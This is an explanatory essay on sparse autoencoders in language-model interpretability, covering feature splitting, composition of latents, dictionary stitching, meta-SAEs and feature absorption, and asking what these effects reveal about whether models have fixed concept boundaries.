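# Feature splitting and absorption as evidence about the granularity of concepts in language models

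## What is a feature, and what would a fixed concept boundary be?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger one into many separate parts, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers apply SAEs mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose inner workings develop as they learn to predict text and are not written by hand. Many of the parts look like concepts. One becomes active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another on discussions of neuroscience. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's origins to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

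Where a small SAE has one broad part, a larger one often has several narrower parts. Researchers call this feature splitting. In feature absorption, a broad part fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a narrower part activates on them instead. Both effects bear on whether a language model has concepts with boundaries of their own or whether the divisions come from the SAE. There is a precedent in psychology, where projects used data to group mental tests and then compared the groups with textbook categories.

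### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers use as input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small model with a layer of 512 neurons. Each activation in that layer is a list of 512 numbers, which can be pictured as a vector, an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions.

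A single neuron often responds to several different things. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The linear representation hypothesis looks for concepts elsewhere. According to it, each concept has a direction in activation space, usually one that runs across many neurons, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

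x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction for concept i, and aᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. The activation for a token in a French sentence about a terrier might contain a large amount of a "dog" direction, some of a "French text" direction and small amounts of others. "Linear" describes only how a layer stores the concept. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) notes that the text pattern a direction tracks can be highly non-linear.

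A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of language plausibly needs far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model uses more directions than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three directions lie in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the other two. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the activation measures 1 along its own direction and −½ along each of the others. Setting negative values to zero then recovers exactly 1, 0, 0, so three concepts fit into two dimensions without error. But if all three are present equally, they cancel and the activation is zero, just as if none were present. Overlap therefore causes little error only while concepts are sparse, meaning that few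 of them occur together.

The word "feature" has caused some confusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things it can refer to: single neurons, directions, units of an SAE, and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point to philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, the internal item that carries information, and its content, what the information is about. For example, a direction in activation space is a vehicle whose content might be "being a dog".

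Questions about granularity, or how finely concepts are divided, require a distinction between features and latents. A feature is a property that the model is hypothesized to represent. A latent is a unit of one particular SAE, and it may or may not match a feature. Despite their names, feature splitting and feature absorption happen to latents.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a trained model nobody knows the directions or the amounts in advance. An SAE estimates both from a large collection of activations. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it starts from an activation x with n numbers and computes a list f with m numbers, one for each latent, where m is usually much larger than n:

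f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

This step is the encoder. W_enc is a matrix of learned weights that produces one score per latent, and b_enc adds a learned offset to each score. The function σ sets negative scores to zero, and in some designs weak positive ones too. A latent is active on an input if its entry in f is above zero.

The decoder turns f back into an approximation of the original activation:

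x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. If only latents 7 and 40 are active, at strengths 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction is twice the direction of latent 7, plus half the direction of latent 40, plus the constant b_dec. The dictionary is the full set of latents and their directions.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two main terms:

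L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty. In a common version, S(f) is the sum of the entries of f, so every active latent adds to the loss, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to reconstruction error. A design called TopK needs no penalty because it keeps only the k highest scores on each input. Neither term of the loss depends on what the latents mean. Training also doesn't use a direction's effects on the model's output, as Bricken and colleagues point out, so those effects can serve as a later check.

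The researcher chooses the dictionary's width, which is its number of latents, and its sparsity. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input. A higher λ gives a lower L0 and a less accurate reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on the same layer with widths from 512 to 131,072. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The team set λ at 5 because low loss at that value tended to go with interpretable latents, but said that other values might well work better.

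We therefore can't tell how many features a model has from the width of a dictionary alone. Shi and colleagues use separate notation for the two quantities, since researchers choose the width but nobody knows the number of features.

### Labels, probes and ablation

Training produces numbered latents without labels. To label one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages that activate the latent most, and looks for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues illustrated their latents with passages from the top 20. Leask and colleagues gave another language model texts that activate a latent to varying degrees and had it write a short explanation.

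A label of this kind best describes a latent's strongest activations. For the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, these are almost all references to the bridge, while weaker activations include similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues measured whether the concept is present when the latent is active, but found it harder to quantify whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. In absorption, the latent is inactive in some cases where the concept is present. A list of top passages cannot reveal these cases because it includes only passages where the latent is active.

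People also find themes easily. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an earlier language model. Annotators looked at sets of sentences and saw a pattern in 80% of those with the highest activations along single coordinates, 82% of those with the highest activations along random directions, and 14% of those drawn at random. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model has a corresponding feature.

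A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one chosen property, such as "begins with S", from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes the component, for instance by setting one latent to zero, and runs the rest of the model. If the output changes as expected from the component's label, the component contributed to that behaviour.

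### Three claims about boundaries

The statement that a model has fixed concept boundaries combines at least three claims:

- **Privileged level.** One degree of detail is the model's own, and coarser or finer descriptions are derivative.
- **Definite membership.** For each concept there is a fact about which cases fall under it and which do not.
- **Tool independence.** The same units appear whatever width, sparsity or other settings the researcher chooses.

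Readers can easily mistake evidence against one of these for evidence against all of them. Three imaginary models, and the concepts animal, dog and terrier, show how one can hold without the others.

Imagine a model with separate directions for "animal", "dog" and "terrier". Its later layers use "animal" for some predictions, "dog" for others and "terrier" for a few. Each direction is plainly on or off for any given text, and every dictionary contains the same three latents. No level is privileged, even though membership is definite and the dictionaries agree. An Airedale is a terrier, a dog and an animal at once, and nothing requires us to pick one of these as its concept.

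A different model has "dog" as its only level, and every dictionary contains a latent for it. Activity along the "dog" direction is high for terriers, lower for wolves and lower still for foxes, and the later layers respond in proportion, with no threshold. This model has a privileged level, but nothing in it determines whether a wolf counts as a dog.

Finally, suppose "dog" is the only level and has a sharp boundary. Activations still differ slightly between terrier texts and poodle texts, but later layers don't use the difference. A narrow dictionary has one dog latent, while a wide one reaches a lower loss with a latent for each breed. Only tool independence fails, because the latents change with the dictionary's width even though the model stays the same.

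A difference between two dictionaries is therefore direct evidence only against tool independence, and any conclusion about the model requires a further argument. Agreement between dictionaries is also limited evidence, because in the model with three directions every dictionary agrees and there is still no privileged level.

Williams and colleagues dispute the privileged level in particular. They object to the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", a single natural way to divide a network into parts regardless of what one wants to explain. They compare this to biology, where the firing of a nerve cell is a simple event at one level and the work of many ion channels at another, and neither account is more real. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a good reason not to assume that splitting is a defect, but some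 levels can still be better than others. If the later layers do not use the difference between terriers and poodles, separate latents for the two breeds fail by these criteria. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Psychology has the same dispute about the human mind. A cognitive ontology is a list of the mental categories that the science recognises, such as memory, attention and language, and the relations between them. Researchers normally start their experiments from such a list. In *Language and/or memory*, Piai, Madan and Francken (2025) doubt that there is a single true one, partly because the same brain mechanisms can look like one kind or several depending on how abstractly one describes them.

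For language models, the most demanding version of the idea is canonical units, which Leask and colleagues define as a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that the set has no variants. Complete means that it leaves out nothing necessary. If the model distinguishes terriers from other dogs, for example, the units must be able to express the difference. Atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. A terrier latent would not be atomic if its direction were the sum of a dog direction and a few directions for size and temperament.

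Uniqueness is close to tool independence, although a poor method could still miss a unique set that exists. Atomicity amounts to treating the finest level as privileged. The definition does not require definite membership, so even canonical units could have gradual boundaries, as "dog" does with wolves and foxes.

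## What happens to features when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting in 2023, after training SAEs of several widths on the same layer of one small model. Their clearest case was base64, which encodes binary data, such as email attachments, as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary had a single base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every token of such a string. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

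Two of the three features were easy to label, since one responded most to letters and another to digits. The team could not make sense of the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. It was active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the team had not been looking for.

The split between letters and digits also matches a difference in what the model predicts. Neighbouring digits usually form a single token, so another digit rarely follows a digit token, and the digit latent raised the probability of digits much less than the letter latent did. Splits among latents for the word "the" also matched differences in prediction. In the narrowest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose made general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In a wider one, a latent for "the" in machine learning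 texts made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while one for "the" in abstract algebra did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

Templeton and colleagues also saw splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. One "San Francisco" latent in the dictionary of 1 million latents became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. But some latents in the larger dictionaries did not split from a broader one. For example, a group of earthquake latents appeared near the San Francisco ones at 4 million and 34 million, and no nearby latent in the smallest dictionary resembled them.

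Whether a concept gets its own latent depends on how often it appears in the training text. Chemical elements that were mentioned often almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not, and wider dictionaries covered rarer elements. As a rough rule, a concept had an even chance of its own latent if it appeared about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of latents that are ever active. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would then need a dictionary with about a billion such latents. Even the widest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all.

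A dictionary can capture a concept without having a latent dedicated to it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. A narrower dictionary leaves gaps in the list of elements because it has too few latents to cover them all. Those gaps have little to do with granularity, since a rare element is no finer a concept than a common one.

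### The "true features" conjecture

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which an SAE of unlimited width would find. A narrow dictionary would summarise these features with fewer, less specific latents. If so, choosing the right width matters less than one might think. Splitting would bring the dictionary closer to units that the model already has, and the finest level would be the privileged one.

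The team's own results showed latents merging as well as splitting between one dictionary width and the next. This does not quite fit the idea that broad latents simply summarise groups of finer ones. In that case, we might expect a tree, with every fine latent under one broad latent.

The LessWrong post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024) offered a different explanation. Suppose the model has one feature for the word "the" and another for mathematical prose. An SAE with a latent for each has to activate both whenever "the" occurs in a mathematical text. A single latent for "'the' in mathematical prose" can replace the two, so the sparsity penalty favours it. A wider SAE has room for further combinations, such as "the" with mathematical prose and topology, or "the" with mathematical prose and abstract algebra. The latents therefore become more specific as the SAE grows,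 even though the model's features haven't changed.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with colours and shapes. Imagine a model with three colour features (red, green, blue) and three shape features (circle, square, triangle). A dictionary can have one latent for each of the six, in which case a blue square activates two. Or it can have one latent for each of the nine combinations, and a blue square activates only "blue square". The difference in width grows quickly with the number of attributes:

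| What the model represents | One latent per value | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 attributes with 3 values each | 6 latents, 2 active | 9 latents, 1 active |
| 3 attributes with 10 values each | 30 latents, 3 active | 1,000 latents, 1 active |

The saving also occurs when the penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths. Suppose "blue" and "square" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A combined latent, with a direction of length 1 halfway between those two directions, gives the same reconstruction at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the loss is lower.

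With 30 latents the second row's combinations don't fit, but with 1,000 they do. So composition, in which one latent stands for several separate properties, becomes more feasible as the dictionary grows. It is easy to mistake for splitting. Someone who follows the "square" latent from the narrow dictionary to the wide one sees it replaced by "red square", "green square" and "blue square", as if the model had three finer concepts of a square. They can recognize the composition only by noticing that "blue square" also replaces "blue".

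Till also worried that latents for combinations of common features could crowd out rare features. If a model has two common features and a rare one, an SAE with three latents may use one for each common feature and the third for their combination, leaving out the rare feature. A fourth latent may not help, because the common features can occur together in different proportions, and each proportion could take up another latent.

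In the replies, one commenter argued that an SAE with unlimited width and data could have a separate latent for every possible input. It would reconstruct every input perfectly with only one latent active, but its dictionary would contain none of the structure that researchers are looking for. Till doubted that a simple encoder could keep latents for similar inputs inactive, but otherwise mostly agreed. The commenter's argument is a serious problem for the conjecture as Bricken and colleagues stated it, since reconstruction and sparsity alone do not stop the splitting at the true features. The commenter still preferred too much splitting to too little, reasoning that researchers can trace a mechanism through split features.

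Others used toy models, in which the experimenter chooses the features and so knows what they are. One participant posted an example in which the SAE had learned only combinations of the original features and none of the features themselves. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built data out of features that occur in sets to test whether SAEs would learn the sets. A reader thought that finding the sets was a success. Anders replied that he had counted it as a failure because the aim was to recover the known underlying features, but conceded that an SAE may have no way to learn which features the experimenter started from. If "blue" and "square" always occurred together, activations alone would give us little reason to call them two features and not one. The case for composition is stronger when the parts also occur separately,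 as "the" and mathematical prose do.

Till also proposed a test that penalizes latents with similar directions. If the true features lie nearly at right angles, the penalty should reduce accuracy only slightly. A commenter tried it with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model, and the reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0. The drop is small, but it comes from one quick run. The result shows only that a dictionary with more separate directions can describe the activations almost as well, not whether the model uses those directions.

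### Stitching dictionaries together

The debate did not settle how much of a wider dictionary is new and how much repeats a narrower one. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, introduced a way to measure this, and Leask and colleagues developed it into a systematic comparison. They insert one latent from a wide dictionary into a narrow one trained on the same activations and check whether the reconstruction error falls or rises.

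Adding a latent from the wide dictionary to the narrow one lowers the reconstruction error if the latent supplies something the narrow dictionary lacked, and raises it if the latent duplicates what is already there. Suppose an activation contains 2 units of "dog", and the narrow dictionary's dog latent already provides them. A terrier latent from the wide dictionary, with almost the same direction, adds about 2 more. The reconstruction then contains about 4 units of "dog", and the squared error along that direction rises from 0 to about 4.

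Leask and colleagues call a latent of the first kind novel. They call a latent of the duplicating kind a reconstruction latent, since it reconstructs information that the narrow dictionary already covers. Testing every possible combination of latents would take too much computation, so they sort them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For each latent in the wide dictionary they find the most similar one in the narrow dictionary:

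s = max over j of (wᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

Here wᵢ is the direction of latent i in the wide dictionary, and vⱼ ranges over the directions in the narrow one. If s is below a threshold, the latent counts as novel.

The study mainly used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with widths from 768 to 98,304 features. As width increased, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The cosine similarity threshold was 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

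In the comparison of the two narrowest dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the wider one were novel. One responds to the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the narrow dictionary respond to "suggest" and "note", to "surely" and "no doubt", and to "protect" and "security", and none has a similarity to it above 0.36. The narrow dictionary also did noticeably worse on text where the "make sure" latent was active. Inserting all 657 novel latents into the narrow dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%.

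The threshold separates novel latents from reconstruction latents only roughly. When Bussmann and Leask inserted the latents one at a time, 628 of the 657 novel latents lowered the error, as they should, but so did 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents, almost a third. They called their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries from the public Gemma Scope collection, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and the best threshold there was 0.4, or about 66 degrees. The exact share of novel latents therefore depends on the threshold, but it is much more certain that both groups exist. Chance differences between training runs can't explain most of the novelty, because 94% of latents had a close match when the two dictionaries were equally wide.

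Reconstruction latents can replace the old latents but can't just be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents whose similarity is above the threshold, then swap whole linked groups, so three narrow latents might replace one broad one. An individual swap almost always lowered L0 and usually raised the error slightly. Reconstruction latents mainly make the description sparser, whereas novel latents make it more accurate. By inserting the novel latents and then swapping the rest, the team could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288.

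Bussmann and Leask also built Frankenstein's SAE by repeatedly adding latents from wider dictionaries, but only those unlike any it already had. With 40,214 latents, it reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. This suggests that many latents in the ordinary dictionary add little new information, although the comparison isn't fair because Frankenstein's SAE activates far more latents at once. With 10,485 latents, it had an L0 (the average number of active latents) of about 110, compared with 44 for a slightly wider ordinary dictionary.

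Some linked groups looked like plain splitting. In the discussion under their post, the authors reported that a single weekday latent in the narrowest GPT-2 dictionary was replaced by latents for individual days in the dictionary with 49,152 latents. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the day latents' directions. Other reconstruction latents were each similar to several latents in the narrow dictionary, as we would expect of "blue square", which lies at 45 degrees to both "blue" and "square".

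### Three kinds of growth

A wider dictionary can therefore contain new information, finer divisions or compositions, and each has different consequences for the granularity of concepts.

New information in the larger dictionary shows that the narrow one was incomplete. This is consistent with a model that has fixed concepts at a single level of detail, some of which the narrow dictionary had no room for. The missing chemical elements are examples of such concepts, and "make sure" may be another.

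No single level of granularity is privileged if the model uses both "weekday" and "Tuesday". The latents for "the" in algebra and in machine learning lead to different next words, so they are not arbitrary slices of one concept. But a wide dictionary can also lose the broader level. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), "punctuation marks" splits into commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general, which may be the category that affects the model's behaviour. The broad latent may also survive but fail to activate on some of the examples it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) investigates this problem, known as absorption.

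Composition makes latents more specific even though the model has no finer concepts. The model has the same six features before and after the dictionary grows, but the wider dictionary has nine colour-shape latents. If we inferred the model's granularity from the wider dictionary, we would get it wrong, and the error would grow with every increase in width.

"'The' in abstract algebra" could be a finer division of "the" or a composition of two features, and the difference in next-word predictions doesn't settle which. A feature for "the" could raise the probability of nouns and a feature for algebra could raise the probability of algebraic terms, so together they would favour "quotient" and "subgroup". Showing that the combination is a separate unit would require an effect on the output that the two features don't produce together.

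### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues looked for composition more directly with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It represents each direction as a sum of a few simpler directions, called meta-latents. If "blue square" is a composition, the meta-SAE should decompose its direction into "blue" and "square".

The meta-SAE for the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents had only 2,304 meta-latents, about one for every 21 latents, and used 4 of them per latent on average. With so few meta-latents, it couldn't represent each latent's direction separately and had to use components that many directions share.

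The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent also mixed meaning with spelling, combining sports activities, sports leagues, references to Ireland, and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

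To test whether such breakdowns make sense beyond a few good examples, the team gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents that were active for one latent and asked it to choose that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of a random sample of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the meta-latents are related to the latents they make up. But the four wrong options came from random latents, so a general sense of the topic would often be enough to choose correctly. For example, the description "sports" would help the model pick rugby over tax law and punctuation, but would help much less if the alternatives were cricket and football.

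The meta-latents also resembled latents from narrower dictionaries trained in the ordinary way. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary dictionary of similar width and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. So latents in the wide dictionary look at least partly like sums of latents from a narrow one.

The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the latents' decoder directions, so its decomposition of them is partial. The unexplained variance could include what is specific to each latent. For example, the components of "Einstein" would suit the astronomer Johannes Kepler just as well, apart from electricity and the letter E.

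Even a perfect breakdown of the "Einstein" latent into general components would not settle which description is better. Texts about Einstein are nearly always about a scientist, so we should expect the "Einstein" and "scientist" directions to have something in common. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, treats decomposable latents as a fault to reduce, but accepts that "Einstein" may still be a good use of a latent. The latent is not atomic, as a canonical unit must be, but a researcher studying how the model recalls facts about Einstein may well prefer it to six general components.

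### Is there a right width?

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. Narrow dictionaries are incomplete because they leave information out. Training a larger SAE helps with this, but it also tends to produce more latents that aren't atomic, because they can be decomposed into other features.

Their practical advice was to try several widths and choose whichever suits the task. They tested this on eight datasets, with questions such as whether an Amazon review is positive or which language a text is in, and let a classifier use only the most helpful latent. Accuracy didn't rise or fall consistently with width, and the pattern varied across datasets. In a second test, they removed the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether the model's information about other concepts stayed intact. Scores tended to get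 worse as width increased, though not at every step.

They were uncertain whether canonical units exist, and suggested that finding them would require other methods. They also acknowledged studying only two models and no dictionaries on the scale of the one with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. Since the GPT-2 dictionaries stop at 98,304 latents, the claim about every width is an extrapolation. The reasoning supports it better than the data do, because the sparsity penalty still rewards combining features in a larger SAE. Later theory also supports them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading an SAE as the one true set of features.

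This evidence weakens only one of the three claims about boundaries, that they are independent of the tool. GPT-2 could still have canonical units that none of the eight dictionaries found. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) observed that SAEs tend to "over-split" an intuitively single concept into many latents, and reproduced this in toy models. In the toy models, at least, some of the splitting must come from the SAE.

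If the training objective is partly responsible, a different objective should give different latents at the same width. Levinson tested this on GPT-2 Large by training an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalising the SAE for every direction the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. Width and L0 stayed fixed at 20,480 and 64. The average correlation in activity between pairs of latents fell by 7.5%, and descriptions of the latents became somewhat more reliable, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Where an ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", the jointly trained SAE had one for "excessively", as in "too hot", and another for "also", as in "me too".

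So width isn't the only setting that changes where the divisions fall. The penalty's effect was modest, though, and only 51.6% of the matched latents became easier to describe. A stronger penalty made matters worse, raising the correlation between latents by about 3% and the reconstruction error by at least 13%. Levinson's explanation is that some directions are similar because the things they represent have something in common, and forcing them apart distorts the description.

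## Why does a general feature fail to fire on some of its own cases?

A broad latent can remain in a wide dictionary but fail to fire on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues looked for such gaps in how models represent spelling. A language model receives "short" as one token, not as a string of letters, so it has to learn during training that the word starts with S. Spelling suits this test because it is clear which words start with S, and therefore which words an S latent should cover.

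The team gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word's token. Then, in each Gemma Scope dictionary, they looked for the latents whose encoder weights were most similar to each probe. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the rest.

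### An S latent that misses "short"

In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the best match for S was latent 6510, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of words activating the latent that start with S) with recall (the share of S words that activate it), and a perfect score is 1. Judging by the words that activate latent 6510, the obvious label for it is "starts with S". But it doesn't activate on "short", even though the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word.

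Where latent 6510 fails to fire, a different latent, 1085, is active. It responds to variants of the word "short", such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, it activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds about the same amount of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues used two ablations to test whether the model relies on that S component. In the first, they set one latent at a time to zero and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. In the second, they took the S component out of latent 1085's direction before removing the latent, and the effect disappeared. The spelling therefore depended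 on the S component, not on anything else that latent 1085 represents about "short".

The model has a general S direction and uses it to spell "short", but the dictionary spreads that direction over several latents, none of which is active on every S word. Latent 6510 does not fire on "short" because the "short" latent represents the S direction instead, which is an example of feature absorption. If we took the cases covered by latent 6510 as the boundary of the model's concept, we would wrongly exclude "short".

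The ablations cover one word in one dictionary, but other results fit the same explanation. The letters most affected by absorption varied widely between SAEs, whereas boundaries in the model should stay the same when only the dictionary changes. Some of these SAEs came from different layers, though, so part of the variation could reflect differences within the model. The team also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs this worked well on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since switching off latent 6510 can't affect a word on which it is already inactive.

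### Why training favours the gap

The specific feature "short" is present only when the general feature "starts with S" is also present. Chanin and colleagues call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. They built a toy model to test whether this relation is enough to cause absorption.

The toy model had four features, with directions at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. Each had strength 1 when present. The first was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The SAE had four latents, enough for one per feature, and it recovered all four features when they occurred independently. The team then allowed the second feature (the child) to occur only with the first (the parent), while keeping it at 5% of inputs. The parent's latent now activated only when the parent was present without the child. The child's latent activated whenever the child was present,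 and its decoder direction combined the two features.

The encoder creates the gap by subtraction. If p is the parent's direction and c is the child's, the encoder weights of the parent's latent are p − c. The score for an input with the parent alone is

(p − c) · p = 1

and the score for an input with both is

(p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

so the parent's latent is off. The child's latent then supplies p + c, which is the whole activation, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

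The reward for this arrangement is a lower sparsity penalty. Suppose that every decoder direction has length 1. Since p + c has length √2, the child's latent needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, to supply both features. The two arrangements compare as follows, leaving out the two unrelated features, which cost the same in both:

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
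| Parent alone | 20% | 1 active, strength 1 | 1 active, strength 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 active, total strength 2 | 1 active, strength 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 active | 0 active |
| Average over all inputs | | L0 0.30, total strength 0.30 | L0 0.25, total strength 0.27 |

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their activation strengths. The "blue square" latent also lowers it, but "blue" and "square" can occur separately. A child feature never occurs without its parent, so a latent that always adds both never adds a feature that is absent.

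Chanin and colleagues also proved that the penalty falls steadily as a dictionary moves from no absorption to full absorption. Their proof does not limit the length of the decoder directions, which makes the drop in the penalty look larger (from 0.30 to 0.25). With the length fixed at 1, the penalty falls by less, but it still falls at every step. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only dictionaries along this one path, so it does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The toy SAE shows that training can still produce absorption.

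Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength was allowed to vary, the parent's latent activated weakly, at 0.22, on inputs where both features had strength 1. It did not activate when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. A combined direction contains the parent and child in a fixed ratio, and the weak activation of the parent's latent corrects that ratio. In another test, where the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

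Absorption also occurs without a penalty term in the loss. It appeared in a toy TopK SAE, where covering parent and child with one latent lets another latent fire, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

### Measuring absorption

To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter. They calculated it in four steps:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. A probe that may use only a few latents starts with one and gains another as long as each addition raises F1 by more than 0.03.
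2. Collect the words on which all the main latents are silent but the ordinary linear probe correctly detects the letter. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate how much the removal of each active latent would harm the model's spelling of each word.
4. Count a case of absorption if the most harmful removal leads the next by at least 1.0 and that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

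The rate is the number of cases divided by the number of words on which the probe correctly detects the letter.

The team set the three thresholds by inspecting examples. They expected similar results from a minimum F1 gain between 0.01 and 0.05, a lead between 0.5 and 3.0, or almost any similarity cut-off between 0 and 0.05. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the measure counts a case by mistake.

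The measure probably misses more cases than it wrongly includes. It requires a single dominant latent, so it excludes words on which two or more latents share the S direction. It also requires the main latents not to fire at all, so it would exclude the toy example in which the parent's latent dropped to 0.22, although most of the parent's direction had moved to the child's latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and their own SAEs for the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Average absorption rates reached about 35%, and were higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The effect of width makes sense because a dictionary needs a latent for "short" before that latent can absorb anything, and wider dictionaries have more latents for single words.

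The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) found the same trend with width in a larger comparison of more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. Shi and colleagues report that absorption worsened between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents in every design except Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Reconstruction and the quality of automatically written labels both improved over the same range, so choosing a width by these two measures would tend to increase absorption.

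Changing the sparsity doesn't solve the problem either. In the spelling experiments, dictionaries with a low L0 had letter latents that were rarely wrong when active but missed many words, while those with a high L0 had latents that caught more of the right words but also many wrong ones. On average, the best compromise was an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best L0 varied by letter, and Z did best at the lowest. No SAE latent matched the linear probes.

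### Splitting without gaps

A letter latent can also split without leaving arbitrary exceptions. In one layer 0 dictionary, the team found that latent 7112 is active on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". A probe using both latents had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than a probe limited to one, and each further latent added less than 0.01.

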